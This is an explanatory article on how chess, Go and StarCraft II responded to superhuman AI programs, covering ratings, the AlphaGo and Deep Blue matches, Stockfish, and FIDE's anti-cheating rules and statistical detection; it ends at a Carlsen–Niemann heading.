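# After the champions lost: how chess, Go and StarCraft II changed their rules for AI, and how AI contests are now set up

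## What do these games demand, and how is playing strength measured?

Computer programs have beaten professional players at chess, Go and StarCraft II. They overtook the best human chess players around the turn of the century and the best Go players in 2016 and 2017. In StarCraft II, a video game, the AI company DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat two professionals in December 2018, on terms that people still dispute. Since then the people who run these games have had to decide what help a player may use, whether the games themselves need altering, and how to make a contest between a person and a program worth watching.

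### The games

In chess, two players take turns moving pieces on a board of 64 squares. Each starts with 16 pieces and both see the whole position, so the only unknown is what the opponent intends. The International Chess Federation, FIDE (2022), sets out the rules in its *Laws of Chess*. A player wins by checkmate, which means attacking the enemy king so that the opponent has no legal move, or when the opponent resigns or runs out of time. A game can be drawn in several ways, including by agreement, when the same position occurs three times, or after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. A win scores one point and a draw half a point. Professional games are slow. The rating regulations of FIDE (2023) count a game involving anyone rated 2400 or higher only if each side has at least two hours for 60 moves. A match is a series of such games against one opponent, and the 2024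 world championship match lasted 14 games.

Go players also alternate turns, and no information is hidden. Black and White place stones one at a time on the intersections of a grid, which is 19 lines by 19 in professional play. A stone stays where it is unless the opponent captures it. To capture a stone or a connected group, a player fills every empty point next to it. Play stops when both sides pass, and whoever controls more of the board wins, though the counting rules differ between countries. Black moves first, which is an advantage, so White receives extra points, called komi. Go associations have changed the size of komi over the years. Professionals get a set amount of thinking time and then overtime, in which they must play each move within a short fixed period. Title matches are usually the best of three, five or seven games. In the most prestigious Japanese matches, a single game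 has traditionally taken two days.

In StarCraft II, which Blizzard Entertainment released in 2010, both players act continuously instead of taking turns, so attention spent on one problem leaves less for the others. *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's announcement of its program, describes the usual professional format as one player against one over five games. Each player picks one of three "races", Terran, Zerg or Protoss, which have different units and suit different strategies, and most professionals specialise in one. The players begin with a few workers, who gather resources for buildings, technology and an army. A player wins by destroying all the opponent's buildings, although a professional who is clearly losing normally concedes long before that. A game can last up to an hour.

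Players divide the work into macro and micro. Macro is managing the economy and production, such as deciding how many workers to build, when to expand and what army to pay for. Micro is controlling individual units in battle, such as pulling back a damaged unit or concentrating fire on one target. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, notes that a player with the weaker army often comes out ahead through better micro. However, Korzekwa also ran a small survey about AlphaStar, found at least three meanings of "macro" in use, and threw out the answers to the question about macro.

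Fog of war and the camera both limit what a StarCraft II player sees. Fog of war hides everything outside the sight range of the player's own units and buildings, so the player has to send out scouts to learn what the opponent is doing. Apart from a small overview map, the screen shows only one part of the battlefield at a time, so the player also has to keep moving the camera. Fog of war applies to both people and programs, but a program can take in a list of every visible unit on the map at once, unless its makers restrict it to a camera view.

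StarCraft II also offers far more options at each step than chess or Go. Chess has 20 legal moves from the starting position, and Go has 361 on an empty board. DeepMind put the average for StarCraft II, as its program represented the game, at about 10^26 possible actions per time step. Many of these differ trivially, such as sending a unit to one point or to the point beside it, so the figure exaggerates the difficulty. There are still far too many for a program to play by listing and checking each one.

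The usual measure of a player's speed is actions per minute (APM). According to Korzekwa, a very fast professional can average well over 300 APM for several minutes, with five-second bursts above 600. But APM also counts commands that do nothing. In a ten-second burst at 600 APM by Serral, then a top player, Korzekwa found that many of the commands were repeats of a single order, which a player can issue by holding down a key. Professionals also switch between groups of units without giving them any orders. Korzekwa played one game normally and another with as many pointless commands as possible. The average rose from 50 APM to 130, and the two games went about equally well.

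Effective APM, which leaves out repeated and empty commands, is meant to fix this, but it doesn't account for a precise click in the middle of a battle being harder than a keystroke back at base. In 15 professional replays, Korzekwa found frequent peaks of 550 to 600 APM outside combat, but only around 200 to 350 during it. These ranges are rough, because Korzekwa sorted combat from non-combat by eye and admits to being no expert at the game.

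### Ratings

Chess measures strength by results. The Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, gives every player a number, and the difference between two numbers predicts the score when the players meet. For player A against player B the formula is

E = 1/(1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

where Ra and Rb are the two ratings and E is the number of points A should expect per game. Equal ratings give 0.5. A lead of 200 points gives about 0.76.

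After a game, each player's rating changes in proportion to the difference between their actual and expected scores. FIDE multiplies that difference by 10 for anyone whose rating has ever reached 2400. In December 2026, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026), Magnus Carlsen led the world list with 2804, and Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura were 12 points behind. FIDE's table gives Carlsen an expected score of 0.52 against either of them. A win would add 4.8 points to Carlsen's rating, a draw would subtract 0.2 and a loss would subtract 5.2.

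Suppose a player rated 2830, slightly higher than anyone on that list, meets an opponent rated 3600, roughly the rating of the best chess engines (programs that play or analyse the game) on some lists. The 770-point difference divided by 400 is 1.925, and 10 to that power is about 84, so E is 1/85, or about 0.012 points a game. Over 100 games, the human's expected score is 1.2 points, equivalent to two or three draws and no wins.

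That figure is less certain than the arithmetic suggests. *Some comments on the Rating system*, an older page of FIDE's handbook, describes the formula as a close approximation to the tables that FIDE actually uses. The two nearly agree for ordinary gaps. At 400 points, the formula gives the stronger player an expected score of 0.91 and the table gives 0.92. But the table follows a normal curve, which has thinner tails than the formula's curve. At 770 points, a normal curve gives the weaker player about 0.003 instead of 0.012, and FIDE's table, which stops at two decimals, shows zero for any gap above 735. Rated players seldom meet across gaps this large, so there is little evidence on which curve is right.

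FIDE has had trouble with wide rating gaps even between human players. From March 2024 it treated any difference above 400 points as exactly 400, so a top player gained at least 0.8 points for beating anyone. Nakamura took advantage of this in September 2025, gaining nine points from 11 wins in small American tournaments against opponents rated as low as 1800. FIDE scrapped the cap for players above 2650 from October 1. Its chief executive, Emil Sutovsky, confirmed that Nakamura had triggered the change, as Chess.com reported in *FIDE Scraps 400-Point Rule For 2650+ Players, 'Triggered By Nakamura'* (2025).

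StarCraft II's online ranking system, the ladder, pairs players of similar strength and gives each a matchmaking rating (MMR) that rises and falls with their results. MMR works on the same principle as Elo ratings in chess but uses a different scale, so ratings in the two games can't be compared directly. The 200 best players in each region make up the top league, Grandmaster.

### Why ratings from different pools do not compare

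Elo's formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 500 points to every player on a list changes no predictions. Someone therefore has to set the scale by fixing the rating of at least one player. The developers of Stockfish, the best-known chess engine, point out in their FAQ that ratings from two lists with different reference points are not comparable. FIDE's ratings come from games between people, while engine ratings come from games between engines, on hardware, at speeds and from starting positions that the list's organisers choose.

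An engine's rating depends heavily on how it is tested. Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, has ratings of 3553, 3627 and 3665 under different test conditions on the Computer Chess Index (2026), a public engine list. The testing group CCRL rated the same version 4093 on one list and 3829 on another (Banks, 2026, *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*). Both CCRL lists use shuffled starting positions, so they do not measure quite the same game as the Computer Chess Index. The highest and lowest of these ratings are 540 points apart, a bigger gap than the one between Carlsen and a good club player rated 2300.

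Draws also pull ratings closer together, and top engines now draw nearly all their games with each other when they start from a balanced position. The Stockfish developers give the example of a 100-game match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. They rightly call this result convincing, but the winner scores only 58.5%, a lead of about 60 Elo points. Starting from positions that favour one side produces fewer draws and larger rating differences between the same engines.

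The obvious way to link the human and engine rating scales is to have people and engines play each other many times. To link them at the very top, a strong human would have to keep playing Stockfish until there were at least a handful of draws and wins, which its developers now consider almost impossible. Online play offers a weaker link. The Computer Chess Index runs some engines as bots on Lichess, a popular chess website, to study how its ratings relate to the site's, but its organisers warn that the two scales are not directly comparable.

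The same caution applies to StarCraft II, where DeepMind's figure of over 7000 MMR for AlphaStar came from an internal leaderboard, not the public ladder. The player's expected score of 0.012 points a game would be correct only if the ratings of 2830 and 3600 were on the same scale, which they aren't. The score is therefore not a measurement, though it gives a fair idea of how hopeless the contest would be.

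### What counts as superhuman

A program is superhuman at a game if it is reliably stronger than the best human players under stated match terms. The definition requires reliability because short matches prove less than they seem to. If two players are equally strong and draws are impossible, each still has a 1 in 32 chance of winning a five-game match 5–0. The terms must be stated because a program can be superhuman under some terms but not under others.

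In ordinary chess, limits on the computer's speed hardly matter any more. Stockfish's developers state that version 18 is stronger than any human even on old or low-end hardware, so slowing the computer down would not let a human win. Speed limits matter more in StarCraft II. Korzekwa writes that simple bots (programs that play a video game by themselves) have for years had superhuman micro, controlling dozens of units individually in battle, and have still lost to highly skilled players. A better program with the same speed might beat everyone, but no one could be sure whether it won through judgement or speed. Korzekwa thinks we already know computers are fast, and that the interesting question is whether they make better decisions.

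### Three kinds of rule

People who say that AI "changed the rules" of a game can mean quite different things.

The rules of the game determine which moves are legal and how a game is won. For chess, FIDE sets them out in the part of its Laws called "Basic Rules of Play". In Go they include komi, which can change who wins. In StarCraft II the rules are the software itself, and Blizzard can change them for everyone by releasing a new version.

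The rules of competition govern how people behave at an event, especially what help they may use. FIDE's Laws put these in a separate part, "Competitive Rules of Play", which covers clocks, scorekeeping and conduct. Article 11.3 forbids players to use notes or outside advice during a game, or to have an unapproved electronic device in the playing venue. A player found carrying one normally loses the game. A federation can make this article as strict as it likes without changing how chess itself is played.

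When a person plays a program, the two sides agree on terms that apply only to that occasion. They need an agreement because the ordinary rulebook assumes human players. FIDE, for example, requires players to make each move with one hand only, a rule that doesn't settle how much computing power a program may use. In chess, the terms might cover hardware, thinking time and any extra pieces for the human. For AlphaStar's StarCraft II matches in December 2018, the terms specified version 4.6.2 of the game, a single map and Protoss for both sides, and allowed the program to read the visible map without moving a camera.

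## How did programs overtake the best chess and Go players?

Chess programs overtook the best human players over about ten years of mostly close matches. Go programs took 19 months, from a first win over a professional in October 2015 to a 3–0 win over the world's top-ranked player in May 2017.

### Deep Blue and Deep Fritz

In February 1996 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, beat IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue 4–2. Deep Blue won the rematch in New York in May 1997 by 3.5–2.5. It was the first computer to beat a reigning champion in a match at standard tournament speeds, according to the Computer History Museum's *Deep Blue team after 1997 Deep Blue vs. Kasparov re-match*.

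Deep Blue relied mostly on brute force. It searched through sequences of possible moves and replies, then scored the resulting positions with a formula that IBM's programmers and chess experts had tuned. IBM says Deep Blue could examine 200 million positions a second.

The match was close. Chess.com's account, *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*, reports that Kasparov won the first game, Deep Blue won the second and sixth, and the other three were draws. A one-game margin over six games is weak evidence about who was stronger, so the match did not show that Deep Blue was superhuman.

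Kasparov also had reason to complain about the terms. He had not seen Deep Blue's recent practice games, while IBM's team could alter the machine between games, as *Man vs Machine* on his own website still stresses. In game 2 he resigned a position he might have drawn. He then accused IBM of giving the machine outside help and asked for its logs, which IBM refused to provide but later put online. He also asked for another match, but IBM declined and retired Deep Blue. Nobody has produced evidence that a person chose its moves. Still, the Chess Programming Wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* reasonably treats the match as a publicity success for IBM rather than a scientific demonstration.

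World champions stayed level with programs for a few more years. Kramnik drew 4–4 with the program Deep Fritz in 2002, and Kasparov drew a four-game match with a version of Fritz in 2003. Other grandmasters did worse. In 2005 a machine called Hydra beat Michael Adams, one of the world's top ten, 5.5–0.5.

Vladimir Kramnik, by then world champion, played Deep Fritz again in Bonn in late 2006. This time the contract dealt with most of what Kasparov had complained about. Under the rules in ChessPro's *Kramnik - Deep Fritz*, Kramnik got:

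- The final version of the program by 1 October, eight weeks before the match. After that its makers could only fix bugs, although "bugs" included obvious positional errors.
- A view of the program's opening book, its stored list of prepared moves, for as long as it was playing from that book. He could see the statistics for each move and how strongly the program preferred it.
- Limits on changing the book. Between games the Fritz team could adjust its preferences and add at most five moves by each side to the opening just played.
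- Notice whenever the position on the board appeared in the program's tablebase, a computed table of perfect results for positions with few pieces. The program could use tables of up to five pieces. If the table showed a draw, telling Kramnik so counted as a draw offer.
- The right to stop after six hours, or after move 56, and finish the game another day.

ChessBase, the company behind Fritz, calls the view of the opening book a "special concession" in *Thirty years! Happy Birthday Fritz (6.1)*. It was a real concession, because a human opponent would never reveal their preparation.

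Kramnik still lost 4–2, according to FIDE's *World Chess Champion Vladimir Kramnik vs. Deep Fritz* (2006). He drew four games and lost two. He lost game 2 by overlooking checkmate in one move, as the Chess Programming Wiki notes. Without that blunder, the match would have been close. But Deep Fritz ran on an ordinary computer with two Intel processors and examined about eight million positions a second, a twenty-fifth of Deep Blue's speed. Its software was better than Deep Blue's, and both software and hardware would keep improving.

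This is why matches on equal terms stopped. Kramnik had been given about the most generous conditions possible without changing the starting position, and there was no reason to expect the next champion to do better, so a sponsor would have been paying for a result everybody expected. Later public contests mostly gave the human extra material or computer help.

### How AlphaGo chose its moves

Deep Blue's approach did not work in Go because Go has far more moves to search, and nobody knew how to write a formula for working out who was winning from a half-finished board. Before AlphaGo, the best programs had beaten top-ranked professionals only with a head start of four or five stones.

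DeepMind built AlphaGo to learn the judgements that its developers couldn't write down. AlphaGo used two main neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour comes from adjusting millions of numbers to fit examples.

The policy network takes a position and gives each legal move a probability. DeepMind trained it on about 30 million positions from games between strong players on an online server, until it predicted the human's move 57% of the time. A copy then played against earlier versions of itself, and training reinforced the moves that led to wins. The value network takes a position and estimates who will win. It learned from another 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game.

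A tree search combines the two. To choose a move, the version of AlphaGo that DeepMind described in the journal *Nature* in 2016 repeated these steps many thousands of times:

1. Starting from the current position, follow the most promising moves through the tree of positions already examined. At each position, pick the move with the highest value of Q + c × P × √N/(1 + n). Q is the average result so far after that move, P is its probability from the policy network, N is the number of visits to all the moves from that position, n is the number to this one, and c is a constant.
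2. On reaching the edge of the tree, add a new position and ask the policy network for probabilities for the moves from there.
3. Evaluate the new position. AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a very fast, rough playout to the end of the game.
4. Carry the result back up the path, updating Q and the visit counts for every move on it.

AlphaGo then played the move that it had visited most often.

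For example, suppose c is 1 and Q is the chance of winning. Move A has P = 0.5, 99 visits and an average result of 0.55. Move B has P = 0.1, one visit and a result of 0.40. A scores 0.55 + 0.5 × 10/100 = 0.60, and B scores 0.40 + 0.1 × 10/2 = 0.90, so the search tries B next even though B's average result is lower. If B's average stays at 0.40, its score falls below A's after five visits in total, and the search goes back to A. If B's results improve enough, the search keeps visiting it. The search can therefore end up preferring a move to which the policy network gave a low probability, but if P is very low, it may take a long time to find that move.

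### From Fan Hui to Ke Jie

All three of AlphaGo's official matches used Chinese rules and a komi of 7.5 points. The players got more thinking time when AlphaGo faced a stronger opponent.

| Opponent | Date | Time for each player | AlphaGo's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan Hui | October 2015 | 1 hour, then three 30-second periods | 5–0 |
| Lee Sedol | March 2016 | 2 hours, then three 60-second periods | 4–1 |
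| Various, online, as "Master" | December 2016 to January 2017 | Mostly three periods of 20 or 30 seconds | 60–0 |
| Ke Jie | May 2017 | 3 hours, then five 60-second periods | 3–0 |

Fan Hui was the European champion, a professional but much weaker than the world's best players. DeepMind's program played him in private in London, and the company announced the result in January 2016. He also played five unofficial games against the program, without the hour of thinking time allowed in the official games, and won two.

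Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles, was a much harder test. He expected to win comfortably. In *8 years later*, he admits that he thought the match was a "casual experiment" when he was invited.

The most famous moment was AlphaGo's move 37 in game 2, a stone placed further from the edge than convention recommends. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) recounts that almost all the commentators said no human would play it, and that DeepMind's engineers found AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human doing so at 1 in 10,000. Lee thought for more than 12 minutes before answering. He lost the game and later said the move had convinced him AlphaGo was creative.

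In *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind co-founder Hassabis (2026) calls the move decisive because the stone was in exactly the right place about a hundred moves later. At the time, however, the professional An Younggil praised both the move and Lee's answer, and thought the lead changed hands several times afterwards. The move shows that AlphaGo was not just copying people, since its search had overruled its prediction of what a person would do.

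Two games later, Lee was behind in game 4 when he played a surprising move of his own, wedging a stone between Black's in the centre with move 78. AlphaGo had also given that move about a 1 in 10,000 chance. It answered badly and later resigned. Hassabis said during the game that the program did not detect that it was in trouble until about move 87. Later analysis suggests that Black had a good answer, so the move worked because AlphaGo misread it, though many brilliant moves against humans work for the same reason.

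Lee won that game with White. The rules called for colours in game 5 to be drawn by lot, but Lee asked for Black, saying that a win with Black would be worth more. DeepMind agreed, and Lee lost the game.

At the end of 2016 an updated version of AlphaGo, playing anonymously under the name Master, began beating professionals on Asian Go servers. Fortune (2017) reported its record as 60–0, including a win over the Chinese champion Ke Jie. The games were fast, which favours a program, so they did not show whether a top professional could do better with hours to think.

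Ke Jie played AlphaGo in Wuzhen, China, in May 2017, with three hours for his moves in each game, and lost all three games. He lost the first by half a point, the smallest possible margin. AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning rather than its lead, and would give up points to make a win safer, so the small margin doesn't mean that Ke nearly won. By then AlphaGo ran on a single machine with four of Google's specialised AI chips, much less hardware than the 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors used by the version that beat Fan Hui.

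DeepMind retired AlphaGo from competition straight after the match and published 50 games that it had played against itself. It never released the program.

### Learning without human games

DeepMind's next version, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play and trained without human games. Its single network produced move probabilities and an estimate of who would win, and it dropped the fast playouts. AlphaGo Zero used tree search to choose its moves in each training game, and DeepMind then trained the network to predict the search's move probabilities and the game's winner. A better network made the search stronger, which gave the network better examples to learn from. After three days, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had played Lee 100–0. A larger network, trained for 40 days, beat Master 89–11.

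AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go. In December 2017 DeepMind announced that AlphaZero had played 100 games of chess against Stockfish 8, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. It had trained for nine hours, though on thousands of Google's chips. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish.

The conditions annoyed many chess programmers. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, objected that:

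- Each side had exactly one minute per move, which wasted the work that had gone into teaching Stockfish when to think longer.
- Stockfish had 64 processing threads but only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already analysed, which was far too little.
- The version was a year old.

Stockfish also had no opening book.

DeepMind changed most of this for its December 2018 paper in *Science*. The main match was 1,000 games at three hours a side plus 15 seconds a move. Stockfish 8 got 44 processor cores, 32 gigabytes of memory and endgame tablebases, the settings used in the 2016 final of a leading engine tournament. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. It also won separate matches against a newer development version of Stockfish and against Stockfish with an opening book, and it still outscored Stockfish with only a tenth of the time.

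The critics were right about the match conditions but wrong about which program was stronger. AlphaZero's 64% score in the first match corresponds to a lead of 100 Elo points, and its 57.5% in the second corresponds to about 52. Some of that drop may reflect the slower games, since engines draw more often when they have more time per move. The hardware still couldn't be equalised, because AlphaZero ran on chips that Stockfish couldn't use.

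### Stockfish today

AlphaZero's lead over Stockfish probably didn't last long. When Stockfish 11 came out in January 2020, its developers rated it 150 Elo points above the version that had lost to AlphaZero. That figure comes from games between engines under different conditions, and nobody could arrange a rematch because DeepMind never released AlphaZero.

Stockfish then adopted neural networks too, but it still uses alpha–beta search, which skips moves once they can't affect the decision. Suppose Stockfish has found a move that keeps the game level, then sees that a second move lets the opponent win a rook. It doesn't need to examine the opponent's other replies, because the second move is already worse than the first. Stockfish also uses many other shortcuts, so it can look much further ahead along important lines than along unpromising ones.

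Stockfish now scores the position at the end of each line of moves it examines with a small neural network called an NNUE, for "efficiently updatable neural network". The computer shogi programmer Yu Nasu invented the design in 2018. The network's inputs describe which pieces stand where, and one move changes only a few of them. Stockfish therefore keeps the totals from the network's large first layer and adds or subtracts what changed, instead of recalculating them. That makes the network fast enough to use millions of times a second on an ordinary processor.

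Stockfish's developers introduced a neural network in 2020 alongside their hand-written scoring formula, and removed the formula completely in Stockfish 16.1. The latest version, Stockfish 19, came out in September 2026. Its network was trained on hundreds of billions of positions, all scored by a network from Leela Chess Zero. Leela is a volunteer project based on the published method of AlphaZero, the program that had beaten Stockfish.

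In the developers' tests, Stockfish 19 gained up to 44 Elo points over version 18. Stockfish was rated about 3650 on CCRL's main engine list in November 2026. Engines on that list play 40 moves in 15 minutes, and Banks explains that the time is adjusted to match the speed of a particular older Intel processor.

### Go players ten years later

Anyone can now use the strongest Go programs. KataGo, which the programmer David Wu released in 2019, is free and open source. It learns from self-play like AlphaGo Zero, but also predicts the final score and who will own each point, which speeds up its training and makes it more useful for study. The Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *알파고 이후 10년, 다시 만나는 인공지능과 인간*, describes it as the program people rate the strongest today, although researchers have found odd strategies that beat it.

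Professionals regularly play such programs informally. According to a discussion on the game designer Frank Lantz's newsletter, no top professional had played one in a proper match with significant prize money until July 2026, when Shin Jin-seo, the world number one, faced KataGo with a two-stone head start.

Most professionals now study with AI. According to AI Productivity's *A Decade After AlphaGo, Professional Go Players Train by Mimicking AI Moves*, which summarises a feature in *MIT Technology Review*, players try to copy the programs' moves as closely as they can, which has made their openings more alike.

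Lee Sedol's view of AI is mixed. He retired in 2019, calling AI "an entity that cannot be defeated". In March 2026 he returned to the hotel where he had played AlphaGo and spoke of a new "era of collaboration", as the Korea JoongAng Daily's *Can't stop AI in Go* reported. He was demonstrating an AI startup's product at the time, which may partly explain his optimism. In August 2026 he described himself as someone who had lost his job to AI, but said there was no need to panic, according to 연 (2026), in *나도 AI로 직업을 잃은 사람...당황할 필요없다*.

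Lee also thinks the programs have made people better at Go. In *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다*, 장 (2026) reports that Lee compared the gap between himself and Shin to the distance between heaven and earth, and said Go shows how quickly people improve when they understand and learn from AI. Lee is 43 and has not played professionally for seven years, so that gap can't all be due to AI.

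## How do chess authorities keep engines out of human games?

Chess authorities ban phones and other devices from the playing area, search players for them, delay broadcasts so that helpers can't follow a game live, and compare players' moves with an engine's. FIDE wrote most of these rules after 2000, but people were cheating with computers before any program could beat the world champion, since a program only has to play better than the cheat to be useful. At the 1993 World Open in Philadelphia, an unknown man in headphones who had entered as "John von Neumann" drew with a grandmaster. Something in his pocket seemed to buzz at important moments, and the organisers withheld his prize after he failed to solve a simple chess problem.

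### The end of adjournments

Until the 1990s, a serious game that was still going after about five hours usually stopped for the night. The player to move wrote down the next move and gave it to the arbiter in a sealed envelope, so that the opponent couldn't prepare a reply to it. Both players then analysed the position, often with assistants, and finished the game another day.

Strong programs made this much harder to defend. Once a grandmaster could leave a computer running overnight on the exact position, the second session partly tested whose computer was better. The 1996 FIDE championship match between Anatoly Karpov and Gata Kamsky was the last world title match with adjournments. (Correspondence chess, where players have days for each move, mostly went the other way and allows engines.)

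Chess also gave up adjournments for reasons other than engines. They upset the schedule and favoured players who could afford good assistants. Weekend tournaments with several rounds a day had no time for them. Digital clocks, which spread during the 1990s, could add a few seconds after every move, so a long game could finish in one session without becoming a frantic rush.

FIDE never abolished adjournments. Its Laws still include guidelines on sealing a move, and Kramnik could adjourn a game in his 2006 match against Deep Fritz. Engines probably hastened the decline of adjournments, which many organisers wanted anyway.

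### Phones and other devices

The Laws banned notes and outside advice long before engines were a concern. Mobile phones later became a problem, at first mainly because they rang during games. In October 2003 Ruslan Ponomariov, then FIDE's world champion, lost a game at the European Team Championship when his phone rang. The 2005 Laws made a ringing phone an automatic loss, and the 2009 edition let players keep a phone in the venue if it was completely switched off.

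By 2014 FIDE was more worried about players using phones to cheat than about the noise phones made. From July of that year, a player who brought a phone into the venue lost the game even if it stayed silent. The current version of article 11.3 lets an event allow players to keep a switched-off device in a bag, as long as they leave the bag where the arbiter agrees and don't touch it without permission. The event's rules can also replace the usual loss of the game with a milder penalty. The arbiter can have a player's clothes, bags or body searched in private, and can punish anyone who refuses.

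A device ban can't stop every scheme. FIDE's ethics commission found that at the 2010 Chess Olympiad, a helper in France had followed Sébastien Feller's games online, checked them with an engine and texted moves to the French team's captain. The captain then signalled each move to Feller by where he stood in the hall, so Feller didn't need a phone. The scheme depended on the games being broadcast live. FIDE banned the three men for between 18 months and three years.

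### The regulations of 2018 and 2024

The Laws set out what an arbiter should do during a game. FIDE investigates cheating under separate regulations, which also cover match-fixing and other offences unrelated to engines.

FIDE's *Anti-Cheating Regulations* (2018) required investigators to establish cheating to their "comfortable satisfaction", a standard between the balance of probability and proof beyond reasonable doubt. Investigators could consider statistical evidence, but the regulations set no numerical threshold at which it was sufficient. The maximum penalties were a 15-year ban and a $25,000 fine. A player who made a manifestly unfounded accusation in public could be suspended for up to three months, or up to six for a repeat offence.

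FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024), which took effect on 18 November 2024, set numerical thresholds for players' statistical scores. If a player's score is above a set threshold, FIDE presumes that the player cheated, and the player has to rebut that presumption if FIDE brings disciplinary proceedings. FIDE's *Table of Changes* (2024) shows that the previous version of the regulations contained the same presumption.

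The 2024 revision allowed FIDE to monitor private online events with prize money or top players. It also spelled out that a private allegation can count as a reckless accusation, although players may still report suspicions confidentially to an arbiter during an event. FIDE deleted a comment about balancing players' right to play "without undue psychological distress" against everyone's right to a fair contest. FIDE's ethics commission was still using the 2024 regulations in July 2026.

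### What players meet now

Even amateurs now face a good deal of security. For its World Amateur Championships in Serbia in November 2025, FIDE (2025) told players to expect:

- A scan before every round, usually lasting no more than 30 seconds, and possibly more scans during or after play.
- A ban on phones, unauthorised watches and pens, earplugs, chess books and any bag larger than an A4 sheet.
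- No conversation with spectators during a game.
- A 15-minute delay in the broadcast of moves.
- Statistical screening of every game, with daily reports to the chief fair play officer, a specialist who works alongside the arbiters.

Officials could also select a player for a more thorough check after the game. They might ask the player to remove their shoes, and the player could not go to the toilet before the check.

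These measures are spreading to more top events. FIDE has announced that in 2026 and 2027, tournaments must apply its fair play procedures to count towards the FIDE Circuit, a season-long ranking of leading players.

Online players can't walk through a scanner, so supervisors watch them by video. Depending on the event, FIDE may require a camera, a microphone and a shared screen. A player who disconnects or turns the camera off can receive a penalty, but FIDE does not treat either act alone as evidence of cheating. The camera can't show the whole room, which is one reason statistics matter more online.

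### How statistical detection works

Counting how often a player's moves match an engine's proves very little, because good players often find the best move, and almost everybody finds it when only one move is sensible. During the 2006 world championship match between Kramnik and Veselin Topalov, Topalov's manager complained about how often Kramnik went to the toilet, then published figures purporting to show that 78% of Kramnik's moves matched the choices of the program Fritz. Such figures are useful when compared with how often an honest player of the same strength would match the engine in the same positions.

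Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, began working on this problem after that match. His is the only method that FIDE has approved. In outline, it works like this:

1. An engine evaluates the available moves in each position. The test leaves out well-known opening moves and positions that one side is already winning easily.
2. A model uses the player's rating to give each move a probability.
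3. Adding up the probabilities of the engine's first choices gives the number of matches to expect from an honest player. The probabilities also give the standard deviation, a measure of how much that number normally varies.
4. The z-score is the actual number of matches minus the expected number, divided by the standard deviation.

In the version that Regan and Guy Haworth published in 2011, the second step uses the formula

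p = b^(e^((d/s)^c))

where b is the probability of the best move, p is the probability of another move, and d is how much worse that move is, in scaled units of a pawn. The numbers s and c depend on the player's rating, and b takes whatever value makes all the probabilities add up to one. Suppose there are only two moves, one of them 0.1 pawns worse than the other, and s is 0.1 and c is 0.5. The better move then has a probability of about 0.67. For a stronger player with an s of 0.05, it has a probability of about 0.73.

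Suppose a player's last eight games contain 200 suitable positions, and the model expects 110 matches, or 55%. If every position had the same 55% chance of a match, the standard deviation would be √(200 × 0.55 × 0.45), or about 7. A player who matched the engine 130 times would have a z-score of about 2.8. That is unusual but does not prove cheating, because an honest player would match at least that often slightly less than once in 400 tests. If the player kept matching 65% of the time over 800 positions, the z-score would be 5.7.

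Regan's full method widens the margin of error because moves in the same game are not completely independent. FIDE combines three tests: how often the player chose the engine's top move, how often the player chose a move that the engine rated equally highly, and how much value the player's moves lost on average.

The method has trouble detecting small amounts of cheating. If the player in the example had taken one move from an engine in each of the eight games, that would have added at most eight matching moves and raised the z-score by about 1.1. The likely increase is nearer 0.5, because the player would have found many of those moves anyway. Carlsen has said that one or two hints in a match would make him almost unbeatable.

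### False alarms

FIDE sets a higher threshold for games played in person than for online games. The table shows how often an honest player would reach various scores by luck.

| z-score | Chance in one honest test | False alarms in 100,000 honest tests | How FIDE uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.50 | 1 in 161 | 621 | Supports other evidence |
| 4.00 | 1 in 31,600 | 3.2 | No special role |
| 4.25 | 1 in 94,000 | 1.1 | Presumption of cheating online |
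| 5.00 | 1 in 3.5 million | 0.03 | Presumption of cheating over the board |

The chance that a player with a z-score of 4 is innocent depends on how common cheating is, and it can be much higher than 1 in 31,600. Suppose officials test 100,000 performances, of which ten involve cheating, and half of the cheats score above 4. The officials will flag about eight players, three of them innocent. If 1,000 of the performances involve cheating instead, they will flag about 500 cheats and still only about three innocent players.

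This is why FIDE can justify a lower threshold online. It puts the odds against fair play at about 1,000 to 1 for a score of 4.25, given the rate of cheating it has observed. That figure is right if about 1% of online performances involve cheating and nearly all of those reach the threshold. If only half do, the odds are below 500 to 1. Over the board, a score of 5 would give similar odds only if at least one performance in about 3,500 involved cheating.

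All these figures depend on the model being right about very rare events, where there is little data to check it against. They also depend on the player's rating being accurate. A teenager who has improved faster than their rating will match the engine more often than the model predicts, without any help. And if an accuser searches through years of games for someone's most suspicious tournament, they are in effect running many tests, so the odds for a single test don't apply.

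### Rausis and Shevchenko

The clearest cases have involved phones. Igors Rausis, a grandmaster who played for Latvia and later the Czech Republic, raised his rating from about 2500 to almost 2700 in his fifties, when most players are getting weaker. He gained many of those points by beating much lower-rated opponents, helped by an earlier version of the 400-point rule that Nakamura later exploited.

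In July 2019, during a tournament in Strasbourg, someone photographed Rausis using a phone in a toilet cubicle. He signed a statement that the phone was his, then admitted to Chess.com that he had used it during a game. FIDE banned him for six years and took away his grandmaster title. An official of its Fair Play Commission said they had been following a player for months because of Regan's statistics. The proof, however, came from the photograph and the confession.

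FIDE officials have not always agreed on how to punish cheating. In October 2024 organisers of the Spanish Team Championship found a phone hidden in a toilet, and FIDE's ethics commission later found the grandmaster Kirill Shevchenko guilty of cheating. It banned him until October 2026, with a further year suspended, but let him keep his title. FIDE reported that the chair of the Fair Play Commission, Andrew Howie, called the decision "too lenient". FIDE later announced that the final decision kept the same dates but revoked the title.

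### Carlsen and Niemann

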